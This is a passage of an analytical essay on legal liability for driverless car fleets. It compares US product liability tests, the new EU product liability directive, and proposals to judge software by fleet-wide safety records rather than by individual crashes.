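
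This calculation does not include human drivers. Suppose they would have caused 100 serious injuries over the same miles, and the fleet caused 20. In the first column, the change would have reduced the 20 to 17, and the calculation compares those two numbers. A much worse fleet that caused 90 injuries, and could have cut them to 87 with the same change, would get the same verdict.

Smith also concludes that the injuries a system has prevented in other situations will generally be irrelevant to whether it caused this injury. A judge might not even let the jury hear about them. Marchant and Bazzi describe lawsuits in which Honda defended its all-terrain vehicles by comparing their safety with that of snowmobiles and motorcycles. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in 1995 that the jury should not have heard the comparison. Marchant and Bazzi argue that, by the same reasoning, a company probably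 couldn't defend a driverless car by comparing it with an ordinary one.

The official commentary on section 2(b) requires courts to consider the product's overall safety when they assess the proposed alternative. An alternative is not good enough if it would have prevented the plaintiff's injury but added other dangers that are as great or greater. In the example, this means counting the people hurt by needless braking. The company can therefore defend itself by using data from its whole fleet to show that the change would have hurt two people rather than one, but not by showing that human drivers are worse.

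Courts don't always separate these arguments. General Motors built pickup trucks with fuel tanks on their sides, and people burned to death after side impacts. The company argued that its trucks were safer overall because rivals' rear-mounted tanks were more exposed in rear-end collisions. According to Marchant and Bazzi, juries largely ignored this argument and considered only side impacts. One jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, though an appeals court later overturned the verdict. Under the Restatement's commentary, General Motors' argument would have deserved consideration if the only alternative had been a tank at the back. But engineers could also put the tank inside the truck's frame, as General Motors did when it redesigned the pickups in the late 1980s.

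American law accepts overall benefit as a defence for some products. Under the Restatement, the design of a prescription drug is not defective if its benefits outweigh its risks for any group of patients. Marchant and Bazzi treat this as a controversial exception, and it doesn't cover cars.

The 80 percent figure would matter more if the firefighter proposed a human driver as the better design. Smith expects some plaintiffs to do this, since a person would have seen the fire engine. If the firefighter proposed replacing the driverless car with an ordinary one, the company could use the fleet's record to show that the replacement would have prevented this injury but caused many others. Courts also generally reject claims that a company should have sold a different kind of product. If the firefighter proposed keeping the software and adding a human supervisor, the company would need evidence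 about supervised cars rather than the fleet's record, such as the Autopilot crashes in which drivers had stopped watching the road.

### Cost, cause and the burden of proof

The $5 million figure is also open to dispute. Smith points out that changing a few lines of code may cost almost nothing. If the change were free, the design in the second column would be defective too, because the change would still prevent two more injuries than it caused. The company would reply that most of the money goes on testing how the change affects everything else the car does.

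Hindsight makes this dispute harder to settle fairly. Once a car has hit a fire engine, an expert witness can nearly always find a software change that would have prevented the crash. The company had to choose beforehand among thousands of possible changes, without knowing which situation would hurt someone. A fair calculation counts every situation in which the changed software would behave differently, not only the one that led to the lawsuit.

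The firefighter also has to show that the alternative would have prevented this crash, which is difficult when software works with probabilities. Smith gives the example of a Google test car that began moving back into a traffic lane in 2016 because it predicted that an approaching bus would give way. The test driver expected the same, but the bus didn't yield and the two collided. Google then changed the software to predict that buses were less likely to yield, which made the same manoeuvre less likely but still possible. Civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true. The firefighter can meet that standard if the new braking software would have stopped for the fire engine nine times in ten, but could lose if it would have stopped three times in ten, even though the design was defective.

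In most states the injured person must prove that a better design was available. Under Barker, Californians have an easier alternative to the consumer expectations test. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. So if nobody can tell whether needless braking would have hurt one person or two, the firefighter wins in California and loses in most other states.

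### Inferring a defect from the crash

The firefighter could avoid much of this by relying on the malfunction inference in section 3 of the Restatement. It allows a jury to infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from other causes. The rule mostly applies to manufacturing faults, but the commentary extends it to designs that fail in the same obvious way, such as an aircraft whose wings fall off in normal flight.

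Marchant and Bazzi expect this to work well whenever a driverless car breaks a traffic rule and causes a crash, because judges and juries will treat the violation as enough evidence of a fault. The fire-engine crash is clearly such a case. The firefighter would have to rule out other explanations, such as a second car pushing the first one into the engine, but the car's own recordings should show whether anything like that happened.

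The fleet's average safety does not weaken the inference that the car was defective. Suppose the fleet has 20 injury crashes in a year. In 19 of them, other drivers ran into its cars or people stepped out too late for any car to stop. In the twentieth, the car hit the fire engine. The low total shows that such crashes are rare, but the inference depends on how likely a defect is once such a crash has happened. A good record may even strengthen the inference, since a car that normally stops for fire engines has probably failed for some particular reason.

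The company has a better reply if the figures in the second column are right, which is that its software sometimes misses a stationary object because any more sensitive version would hurt more people. In that case the software worked as designed and the design was reasonable. A court that still inferred a defect would be holding the company liable for a design that passes the risk-utility test. The inference should therefore fail if the company proves those figures, but the company has to prove them and can't simply wait for the firefighter to find the faulty code.

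The company might add that nobody could have foreseen this particular failure. Marchant and Bazzi imagine a car that runs a red light because it mistakes a green balloon for the signal. They think a jury would still blame the company, because it knew its cars might behave dangerously in situations it had not anticipated. Hitting a parked fire engine is a far more foreseeable failure than mistaking a balloon for a signal, especially since NHTSA's Autopilot investigation.

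### What a jury would probably do

Marchant and Bazzi expected juries to be harsh on driverless cars. They thought it reasonable for companies to lose cases like the fire-engine crash. They were more concerned that jurors would add large punitive damages, which are meant to punish, not to compensate.

One reason is that people dislike being hurt by something that was supposed to protect them. In one experiment, people were willing to double their risk of dying in car crashes, fires and diseases to avoid a small chance that a safety device would kill them. Mock jurors likewise awarded more when a safety product had caused the injury. The 80 percent figure that a company has spent years advertising may therefore help the firefighter's case more than the company's.

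Jurors also react badly to companies that put a price on injuries. In 1999 a jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion after a drunk driver hit one of its cars from behind and the fuel tank caught fire. The jurors had seen an old memo weighing the cost of burn deaths, and the company had rejected a safer design that would have cost $8.59 per car. A judge later cut the award to about $1.2 billion. In experiments, mock jurors punished companies that had done a cost-benefit analysis more often and more heavily, and more heavily still if the analysis had put a higher value on life. The risk-utility test depends on a calculation like the one in the table, but that table could be the most damaging document in the trial if the company's engineers had written it before the crash.

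Average safety may help the company more at this stage than under the legal tests. People tend to judge risks by comparison, so jurors who learn that the fleet prevents most injuries may be less inclined to punish the company. Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar whom Marchant and Bazzi cite, has argued that courts and juries will find driverless cars reasonably safe if tests show they are at least twice as safe as human drivers. The fleet in the example is five times as safe. But the judge would have to let the jury hear the comparison, and may admit it more readily on punishment than on defect.

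Two of Marchant and Bazzi's more optimistic points now look weaker. They thought software updates would keep a fleet from repeating a mistake and so make it look less reckless, but Waymo's cars kept passing school buses and entering closed lanes after updates meant to stop them. They also noted that jurors tend to count accidents and ignore how much activity produced them. In one experiment, people judged a company with two accidents in 10,000 trips no more reckless than one with two in 50,000. Marchant and Bazzi expected this tendency to help driverless cars because they would have few accidents, but it hurts a large fleet, whose crashes add up even at a low rate.

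Much of this evidence comes from mock trials and from other products. The main verdict so far, in Benavides v. Tesla, included $200 million in punitive damages, which might have been expected from the mock trials, but that car had a driver. Many cases will never reach a jury. In 2017 a motorcyclist collided with one of General Motors' self-driving test cars in San Francisco, and the company settled even though the police report blamed the motorcyclist. It would have much more reason to settle if its car had hit a parked fire engine and there were a video of the crash.

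### Whether companies can afford to lose

Smith largely agrees about the law but is less worried about the consequences. He concluded that current product liability law is probably compatible with automated driving. He expects companies to pay for a larger share of crashes than carmakers do now, but he also expects fewer crashes.

Smith roughly estimated the cost of liability by assuming that every vehicle in America drove itself and that the industry paid for 54 percent of all crash harm, including pain and suffering. If automation prevented no harm at all, liability would cost about $2,000 per vehicle per year, or 17 cents a mile. If automation cut crash costs by 80 percent, liability would cost about $400 a year, or 3 cents a mile. A robotaxi company could include that in the fare. Smith calls the 54 percent essentially arbitrary, and the estimate optimistically assumes that lawsuits against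 manufacturers are no more expensive to run than lawsuits against drivers. Even if the true cost were twice as high, it would not stop a useful service.

Being safer on average therefore helps the company because it has fewer injured people to compensate, even though no court gives it credit for the injuries it prevents. It still pays for the injuries that remain, so it has a reason to fix the software that missed the fire engine.

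The weakness in this argument is that drivers now pay for much less of the harm they cause than a company running a driverless fleet would. Many drivers have little insurance and few assets, so people with good claims against them never sue. A driverless fleet could therefore cause far less harm and still face larger bills than the drivers it replaces. The firefighter benefits from this difference, since a driver with minimal insurance might have paid very little. Punitive damages are harder to predict. Smith cites a study of state courts in 2005 in which plaintiffs received them in only 1 percent of the product liability cases they won, though other data suggest a higher rate.

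### The European directive

If the crash happened in Europe, the firefighter would probably rely on the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a product liability directive from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Older cars stay under the 1985 rules, though a later software update might change a car so much that it counts as a new product.

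Software is a product under the directive, and a company that makes a product for its own use is a manufacturer, so the firefighter would not have to argue that a robotaxi company sells anything.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what this firefighter or the company's passengers expected. Courts must consider all the circumstances, so the company can present its fleet's safety record as evidence, but nothing in the directive makes average safety a defence. The company would argue that it met the public's expectations by supplying a car much safer than a human driver, while the firefighter would argue that the public is also entitled to expect the car to stop for a fire engine in daylight.

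The directive's preamble favours the firefighter. According to the preamble, people can legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. Manufacturers also can't escape liability by listing every conceivable danger in a warning. The preamble doesn't bind courts as the directive's articles do, but judges use it to interpret them.

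Under the directive, a better product or a later update is not enough to prove a defect, so the firefighter can't win merely by showing that a rival's car would have stopped or that the company fixed the fault the next day. But the firefighter doesn't have to prove that there was a better design either, so the calculation in the table is optional. A recall like Waymo's is evidence of a defect but doesn't create a presumption of one.

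### Obvious malfunctions and opaque software

European courts must presume a defect if the injured person shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The European Union gives the example of an exploding glass bottle, where it considers it needlessly burdensome to require proof of a defect that is beyond dispute.

The company would certainly dispute this, and could argue that a bottle only has to stay in one piece, whereas a car makes thousands of judgments on every trip and will get some wrong. However, few of those judgments are as simple as stopping for a large, stationary, flashing vehicle in good light. A court would probably call the failure obvious, and the case for doing so is strongest when a competent person would almost never make the same error.

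The company may then try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that another vehicle caused the crash. Proving that its fleet is safer on average wouldn't rebut it, just as a bottler can't rebut the presumption by proving that only one bottle in a million explodes, or that its bottles injure fewer people than its competitors' do.

Even if the court decided that the malfunction was not obvious, it would have to presume a defect if technical complexity made one excessively difficult to prove and the firefighter showed that one was likely. The European Union names machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the firefighter would not have to explain how the software works. The company would have to hand over relevant evidence once the claim was plausible, and if it refused, the court would presume a defect for that reason alone.

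### Updates and undiscoverable faults

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a product was probably sound when it went on the market. Under the European Union's new rules, that defence doesn't cover software the manufacturer still controls, and a company that can send updates has that control. It is liable if an update introduces the fault, as happened with Cruise's bus collision and Waymo's failures around school buses. It is also liable if the fault remains because the company didn't send an update needed for safety.

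The directive also has a development-risk defence, for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company itself knew. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after it goes on the market, the relevant period includes that time too. For a robotaxi that receives updates every few weeks, the period runs up to the day of the crash.

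The defence would probably fail here. Engineers have known for years that driving systems can miss stopped emergency vehicles, and they can test for it by parking a fire engine on a test track. The company might do better if the failure needed a rare combination of events, like the one that made Cruise's car misjudge the articulated bus. Even then, it would have to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, not merely that nobody had found it. The fleet's average safety would not help, because it doesn't show whether engineers could have found this fault.

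### Boston Scientific and products that share a fault

European law already had a rule that suits fleets well. In 2015 the EU's highest court decided a case about pacemakers and implantable defibrillators made by companies that had become part of Boston Scientific. Quality checks had found that some of the devices might fail. Surgeons replaced the devices, and German health insurers sued for the cost, but nobody had tested the original pacemakers before they were destroyed.

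The European Court of Justice (2015) ruled that when a medical device has a potential defect, courts may classify all products of the same model as defective. The judgment, quoted in *Don't skip a beat*, bases the manufacturer's liability on the devices' "abnormal potential for damage". The manufacturer also had to pay for any necessary replacements.

Average safety is irrelevant under this ruling too. Most patients were surely better off with one of these pacemakers than with none, but the court did not weigh that benefit against the defect.

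Under the ruling, once a court has found that the fleet's software can miss a parked fire engine, the victim of a later crash should not have to prove that the car in that crash had the same fault. This is close to common sense for software, because every car running that version has an identical copy. The ruling matters more for parts that fail in only some units.

The ruling has two limits. According to Courthouse News, the court justified the higher standard by the vulnerability of patients who depend on pacemakers. A court might decide that cars are different, although a firefighter working in the road is vulnerable to them in much the same way. The European Union has since included the idea of a shared production series in the new directive's preamble, again just after a remark about life-sustaining medical devices. Claimants must also still prove that the defect caused their injury,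 according to the law firm Michelmores. If another car from the fleet hits a cyclist, the fire-engine fault doesn't support the cyclist's claim unless it contributed to that crash.

### Differences between European countries

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, by the law firm Jones Day, described them as racing to meet the deadline. If a country is late, the firefighter can't rely on the directive itself against the company, because EU directives don't bind private parties until national law adopts them. Judges would apply the existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they could. That law already judges products by what people are entitled to expect, but the firefighter might not be able to use the directive's new presumptions or its rules on updates.

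Countries that meet the deadline will have nearly the same rules, because the European Union allows stricter or weaker versions only where the directive provides for them. The most important exception for driverless cars concerns the development-risk defence. Countries that already deny manufacturers this defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 directive, may continue to deny it. Others may remove it for particular kinds of product if they can show that the public interest requires this. In a country that removed it for automated vehicles, the company would be liable even for a fault that no engineer could have found.

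## The proposal to judge the whole fleet and not the single crash

When courts decide whether a driverless fleet's software is defective, they give little weight to the injuries the fleet prevents. Two law professors, Gerhard Wagner in Berlin and Mark Geistfeld in New York, think a *fleet-level test* should settle the question. This test judges software by the overall record of all the machines that run it, while a *crash-level test* judges what the machine did in the accident at issue.

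### Wagner's objection to the human driver test

The obvious way to judge a single crash is to compare the car with a person. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes one version of this test, in which a system falls short if it performs worse than a person taking due care would have in the same conditions.

Wagner summarised his objection in *Robot Liability* on Oxford Law Blogs. He argues that algorithms outperform people in many ways, but that the accidents they still cause are ones a human driver could avoid. A court that applies the human driver test therefore holds the machine to a standard it can't meet.

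In the region where human drivers would have killed 100 people a year and machines killed 40, suppose the 15 new victims all died through errors that an attentive driver would not have made. Under a human driver test, the company would have to compensate all 15 families and would get no credit for the 75 people it spared. It would also have no legal reason to save any of the other 25, because no human driver could have saved them.

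Wagner would compare algorithms with one another and find a defect if the fleet as a whole causes an unreasonable number of accidents. He still expects a large shift of liability from users to manufacturers, because the same software drives every car in the fleet and the manufacturer may therefore be the only party able to prevent accidents.

The complaint that machines cannot meet the human standard is weaker than it sounds, because a court that finds a defect makes the company pay damages but doesn't ban the car. A company that pays for 15 deaths still pays for far fewer than human drivers cause. Wagner's point about the other 25 deaths is better, because a standard based on human ability gives nobody a reason to exceed it.

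### Geistfeld's version

Geistfeld published his proposal in 2017. Abraham and Rabin disagree with it, but in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019) they call it one of the most developed attempts to keep applying the idea of defect to driverless cars.

One operating system drives every car in a fleet, so Geistfeld treats the fleet as a single driver with a very long record. He would judge that driver by the record, whatever the circumstances of a particular crash. The manufacturer would meet its duty of reasonably safe design if testing before sale showed that the fleet, when fully functioning, was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. That means at most half as many crashes, so Waymo's robotaxis, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, would pass easily.

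The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk. Nobody could list every object that a car might fail to recognise, so Geistfeld would use the car's annual insurance premium as the warning. Insurers would calculate the premium from fleet data, and the manufacturer would disclose it. Two federal regulations, one on testing and one on disclosure, would make the rules uniform across the states.

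Insurers already have some of the data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that compared insurance claims over 3.8 million driverless miles with claims for human-driven cars in the same zip codes. Injury and property damage claims were both substantially less frequent for the driverless cars. Insurance is harder to price when a fleet moves somewhere new, as Waymo did when it began driving on freeways, because the old claims come from different roads.

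Under Geistfeld's proposal, a company would remain strictly liable for broken hardware, for software malfunctions caused by programming errors, and usually for hacking. People could also sue if the company had not designed or explained the car well enough for safe use, or had protected its customers at the expense of people outside the car.

### When a strange error counts as a malfunction

Under the proposal, liability depends heavily on whether the system was "fully functioning". Suppose the Cruise car that misjudged the articulated bus had injured a bus passenger. If the flaw was a programming error, Cruise would be liable however safe its fleet was on average. If it was a rare wrong prediction by a fully functioning system, Cruise would probably owe nothing, because by its own count the fleet was more than twice as safe as human drivers.

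It isn't obvious which description is right. An engineer who types a minus sign instead of a plus has made a programming error. A network that learned from a million examples and gives a parked fire engine too low a score may contain no such mistake, and nobody can point to a line of code that should have been different. As cars learn more of their driving from examples, fewer of their failures will look like programming errors.

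Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* that the current Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. That works for an airbag, which engineers design to open under particular physical conditions. But engineers give AI safety systems goals such as "do not crash", so every crash departs from their intention and makes the manufacturer strictly liable, however careful it was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. He would instead define a malfunction as performance more dangerous than adequately warned consumers expect. Consumers who know about the risk don't expect it to be zero, so harm alone would not prove a malfunction.

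Geistfeld is right that a crash alone shouldn't be enough to prove a malfunction. A car that brakes at once and still hits a child who ran out from behind a van has not malfunctioned. An inhuman failure is different, because someone who knows the car's crash rate still expects it to stop for a parked fire engine. The premium reflects the amount of risk but not the kind, and bystanders never see it. Geistfeld's 2026 theory could therefore make a company liable for inhuman failures that his 2017 test would excuse, unless courts read the warning very generously.

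### How safe the fleet has to be

Abraham and Rabin think a threshold of twice as safe is too lenient. They cite forecasts that highly automated vehicles will eliminate 80 to 90 percent of accidents, which would make them five to ten times as safe. They add that product law has never judged a design by comparing it with one it has made obsolete. A chainsaw with a trigger guard can be defective even if it is twice as safe as a chainsaw with no guard.

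Geistfeld intended the human baseline only for a transitional period, and wrote that a different one would be necessary once driverless cars became normal. That answers part of the objection, since human-driven cars are not obsolete yet, but it doesn't answer the chainsaw example. If a better guard is cheap, it makes no difference whether some shops still sell saws without one.

Families for Safe Streets, an American road safety group, wants a much stricter rule. Driverless cars would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse than them in any condition they operate in, such as on highways or in bad weather (Streetsblog SF, *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, 2026). Measured by injury crashes, Waymo's cars are between five and six times as safe as human drivers, so they would fail. Counting only crashes that kill or seriously injure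 someone, they are about 19 times as safe and would pass, but that figure is based on about three crashes.

The second half of the rule would stop a company from using safe city driving to hide dangerous freeway driving. It wouldn't catch every failure that a competent person would avoid, because companies don't list "near a parked fire engine" as a condition in their operating limits. Regulators could divide driving into narrower conditions, but then each would have less data. If each city counted separately, Waymo might fail by chance in Austin, where a small sample showed slightly more crashes than for human drivers.

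Testing before sale has the same difficulty with deaths. American drivers cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would have to show a rate below half that, or 0.6. Even if it killed nobody, it would have to drive about 500 million miles to show this with 95 percent confidence, nearly twice what Waymo had driven by June 2026. The test would have to rely on injuries or simulation.

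The software also changes after the test. Updates introduced both Cruise's bus fault and Waymo's school-bus fault into cars already carrying passengers. A manufacturer could repeat the test for each update, but could not drive hundreds of millions of miles on real roads each time.

Wagner noticed a different problem in his own proposal. If courts compare algorithms with one another, only products with the best algorithm will meet the standard. Suppose the best fleet has 50 injury crashes in 100 million miles and its nearest competitor has 60. The competitor's software would count as defective, so the competitor would pay for all 60 crashes, while the leader would pay for none. Wagner doubts that fair competition could survive under such a standard.

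A court might try to hold the competitor liable only for its ten extra crashes, but nobody can tell which ten of the 60 they are. It could order the competitor to pay every injured person a sixth of their losses, but each would then have to bear the other five-sixths. A fixed threshold avoids the problem, and so does the European rule that a better product on the market is not enough to prove a defect. But the more a court tolerates companies that are less safe than the best one, the closer it comes to the leniency that Abraham and Rabin dislike.

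### Buiten on errors that people cannot anticipate

Miriam Buiten, who studies the economics of law, approaches the definition of defect by asking who can prevent the harm and who understands the risk. Manufacturers normally pay only for harm caused by defects, because users can often avoid other accidents more cheaply. Slowing down on a wet road, for example, costs a driver much less than building a car that never skids would cost a carmaker. This reasoning doesn't apply well to a robotaxi, because its passengers can do almost nothing to make it drive more safely.

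People also find it hard to judge the risk. Buiten points out that AI may greatly reduce one kind of error while adding another, and that people cannot easily anticipate errors they would not make themselves, such as an automated car failing to recognise another vehicle. The public may therefore know less about the dangers of an AI product than about those of the product it replaces.

When buyers cannot judge a product's inherent risk, Buiten favours strict liability, under which the manufacturer pays for the harm whether or not the product was defective. The price then includes the expected cost of injuries, so people buy less of a dangerous product even if they know nothing about the danger. Geistfeld's premium would partly address Buiten's concern by giving buyers some of the same information, but it would not help people other than buyers, such as a road crew deciding where to park.

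Strict liability has another advantage in her analysis. If a manufacturer pays only when it falls below a standard, and courts can observe only some of what it does, it can take care over what they observe and neglect the rest. Under a fleet-level test, courts would observe the average. Geistfeld wrote about cars, but the hypothetical X-ray software would also pass his threshold. It misses 20 fractures where radiologists miss 50, which makes it two and a half times as safe, but it misses half of all fractures in abnormal bone. Under this test, the manufacturer would have no reason to look for that group of patients.

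Buiten does not recommend strict liability for every AI failure. She sees advantages in the risk-utility test for design flaws, partly because consumer expectations may be too low when a technology is new and too high later. She also wants courts to rely more on safety standards set by regulators. Such standards could require a car to stop for a fire engine as well as to be safe on average.

### Whether a cheap, known fault would stay in the software

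Suppose human drivers would cause 100 serious injuries and a fleet causes 20. The company knows that a $1 million change to its software would prevent three of the 20. If each injury costs $2 million and everyone with a good claim sues, the company's liability under different rules would be:

| | Without the change | With the change | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet-level test, with a limit of 50 injuries | $0 | $0 | $0 |
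| Risk-utility test | $6 million | $0 | $6 million |
| Strict liability | $40 million | $34 million | $6 million |

The fleet-level test gives the company no reason to spend the $1 million. The company has a strong incentive to reduce injuries from 51 to 50 and none to reduce them further. It might still make the change to protect its reputation, but liability is meant to influence companies that wouldn't make such changes otherwise.

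The best reply is that regulators can deal with particular faults while lawsuits deal with the average. Recall law already works this way, since a good average safety record doesn't excuse a manufacturer from repairing a safety defect. Fodouop (2023) would go further and have NHTSA use the industry's own tracking data and simulations to revise its standards after each crash. Once the agency identified the $1 million change, it could require every company to make an equivalent one. Geistfeld would hold companies liable for breaking the federal rules he proposes, and Congress could also make them liable for breaking these revised standards.

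This is a good reply for faults that regulators hear about, including dangerous behaviour that has not yet given anyone an injury to sue over. Waymo changed its software within two months of the school-bus incident in Atlanta, without an injured child having to sue. But that change did not end the violations, and NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, opened in August 2021, took 28 months to lead to a recall. A recall also doesn't compensate people hurt in the meantime.

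A simpler solution would be an exception to the fleet-level test for faults that the company knew about and could have fixed cheaply. Injured people would then have to prove what the company knew and what the repair would have cost, which would bring back much of the litigation that Geistfeld wants to avoid. But leaving the exception out would be hard to defend if the regulator is slow. Koopman and Widen would go further and keep a rule against negligent driving alongside the fleet-level test.

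### Paying people without finding a defect

If the fleet passes, the people it injures receive nothing under defect law. Health insurance may pay the hospital, but it won't replace lost wages or compensate for pain. Uninsured-motorist cover, which many American drivers have, may not help either. As Abraham and Rabin explain, it pays for losses that the injured person could have recovered from a negligent driver, and a driverless car has no driver.

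Several proposals would therefore compensate injured people whether or not the car was defective. German law already does this for ordinary traffic, and according to *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* (2018), Germany kept this system when it changed its traffic law for automated cars. The owner is strictly liable and must carry insurance. If a defect caused the crash, the insurer can claim the money back from the manufacturer, but the injured person doesn't have to wait for the two companies to settle whether the software was defective.

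Wagner objects that strict liability for users moves the cost away from manufacturers, who control how safe the car is, and that recovering the cost from manufacturers wastes money. This objection is strong for privately owned cars but mostly doesn't apply to a robotaxi company that owns its cars and writes their software.

Abraham and Rabin propose a national fund that would pay for bodily injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles. Manufacturers would finance it, and most injured people would lose the right to sue. The proposal is modeled on workers' compensation, under which an employer pays for injuries at work without anyone having to prove fault. The fund would begin only when highly automated vehicles made up about a quarter of all registered vehicles, a figure they call a placeholder. Ordinary lawsuits would continue until then, so the fund would not compensate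 people injured by today's robotaxis.

Covington's *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a similar plan by the legal scholar Tracy Pearl, based on the American programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. Manufacturers would pay into a fund, and NHTSA would handle the claims. The comparison fits because a vaccine can also protect most people while harming a few who would otherwise have been well.

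In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026), Logue extends the idea to medical AI and robots. A federal law would make companies pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of their AI systems, with benefits set by fixed scales. If the software missed a patient's fracture, the parties would no longer have to argue about whether it was defective, but they would probably still have to settle how much of the harm came from the software and how much from the original fall.

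### What these schemes do to incentives

Requiring a company to pay without blaming it need not make it careless. In the table above, strict liability gives the company the same $6 million incentive to make the change as the risk-utility test, and nobody has to prove that the change was available. The company can also keep looking for improvements that no injured person's expert would have thought of.

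A fund can weaken this incentive if every manufacturer pays the same fee per car, because the company then pays the full $1 million for its change but shares the benefit with its competitors. Covington notes that Abraham and Rabin would eventually base fees on how often each manufacturer's cars crash, which restores the incentive. This works better for a large fleet than for a small one, where a single bad crash could double the fee.

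Caps on compensation cause a different problem. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that robots might become legal persons, with insurance or a fund to pay their victims. Wagner argues that this would protect manufacturers from liability the way a company protects its shareholders. If the insurance paid at most $1 million and an injury cost $3 million, the victim would bear the other $2 million and the manufacturer would have less reason to prevent such injuries. He thinks lawmakers who want a cap should debate it openly.

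Strict liability can also discourage companies from offering a useful service. Buiten notes that a company would pay for all the harm its product causes but might not receive all the benefit, since some of the benefit goes to people who are never hit. She cites a model by Dawid and Muehlheusser in which stricter liability slowed the spread of automated cars and the overall improvement in their safety. The model assumes a single manufacturer. If Smith's rough estimate of three cents a mile is close, strict liability would have little effect on robotaxi fares.

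The sharpest disagreement in the recent work is about health insurance. Logue argues that health insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products, so consumers have no financial reason to avoid them, and manufacturers should bear the cost. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that they should not, because many injured people already have cover for their medical bills and strict liability would make them pay for a second layer through higher prices. If strict liability prevented $6 million of injuries but added $8 million to the cost of insurance, the people it was meant to protect would be worse off.

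A fund could avoid paying twice by covering only what the victim's own insurance does not. But the manufacturer would then no longer pay for the full harm, so it would have less reason to prevent injuries. Neither article's abstract shows how large the duplicated cost would be for cars, and the choice between the two articles' positions depends heavily on it.

Insurers must also be willing to cover the companies. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about this will prove exaggerated. Existing policies already cover some AI liability without mentioning it, and Abraham and Sharkey expect specialised policies to grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion business in America. That doesn't answer Geistfeld, who is concerned about the total cost of cover rather than its availability.

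Logue's proposal requires crashes to happen independently of one another, so that insurers can spread the risk. Cars that share software don't fully meet this condition. A flaw that causes one extra crash a month is easy to insure, but a bad update or a hacker could cause hundreds of crashes in a day.

Courts may be reluctant to make such a large change themselves. *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* (Sie) objects that proposals for strict enterprise liability stretch the principles of injury law too far. Logue would prefer legislation but thinks judges could move toward his rule gradually.

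American judges may get some guidance from the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements. Its AI project covers bodily injury and property damage, and Geistfeld is one of the two scholars leading the drafting (American Law Institute, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). The institute scheduled its advisers to meet on 26 June 2026 to discuss a draft (American Law Institute, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). Geistfeld's articles don't commit the institute to a fleet-level test. Courts will probably face these cases long before the final volume appears, according to Ballard Spahr's *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026).

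## The proposal to hold the machine to a careful driver's conduct in every crash

Under a fleet-level test, a pedestrian hit by a driverless car that ran a red light could get no compensation because the fleet's record is good. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, think the manufacturer should be liable for that crash as a human driver would be. They don't object to measuring averages, but they argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that a driverless car has to meet several conditions at once, and that doing well on one doesn't make up for failing another.

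### Six conditions for acceptable safety

Their conditions are:

- a positive risk balance, measured against people driving similar cars in similar conditions
- little or no risk transfer, especially to vulnerable groups
- almost no negligent driving, and skill at avoiding other people's mistakes
- conformity with the industry's own safety standards, which American law does not require
- no unreasonable risk from any particular behaviour, which is roughly how recall law already works
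- ethical conduct by companies, such as not making a test driver the scapegoat for a badly run test programme

Koopman and Widen use two imaginary outcomes to explain why they want more than a good average. In one, road deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In the other, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, and all the remaining deaths happen because driverless cars roll through stop signs. They admit that neither is likely. The school-bus outcome is objectionable because of who gets hurt, but the stop-sign outcome would be objectionable even if the victims were a random sample of pedestrians, because the cars would kill people by breaking a rule that every driver knows.

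A low average crash rate can also hide driving software that makes a car less safe. Suppose a company adds automatic emergency braking to its cars, which prevents many crashes, and then adds driving software that causes some. The cars may still crash less often than the older cars around them, even though they would be safer with the software switched off. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite an estimate by Noah Goodall, the researcher who adjusted Tesla's figures, that early users of one automation feature crashed 11 percent more often with it on than with it off.

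In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman compares such conditions to air and water, because extra air does not help someone who has no water. Once a car meets all the conditions, he sees no reason to keep it off the road until it is perfect.

### What counts as negligent driving

Negligence is a failure to take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take in the same circumstances. Koopman and Widen would apply that standard to the "computer driver", the computer that steers the car, and make the manufacturer responsible for meeting it. They imagine a car whose maker tells customers to take a nap and leave the driving to the company. While the owner sleeps, the car runs a red light and kills someone in a marked crosswalk, and the police arrest the owner. Koopman and Widen think the manufacturer should be responsible instead.

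The red light makes this an easy case because American courts generally treat a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse as automatically negligent. When no specific rule applies, a jury asks what a careful driver would have done.

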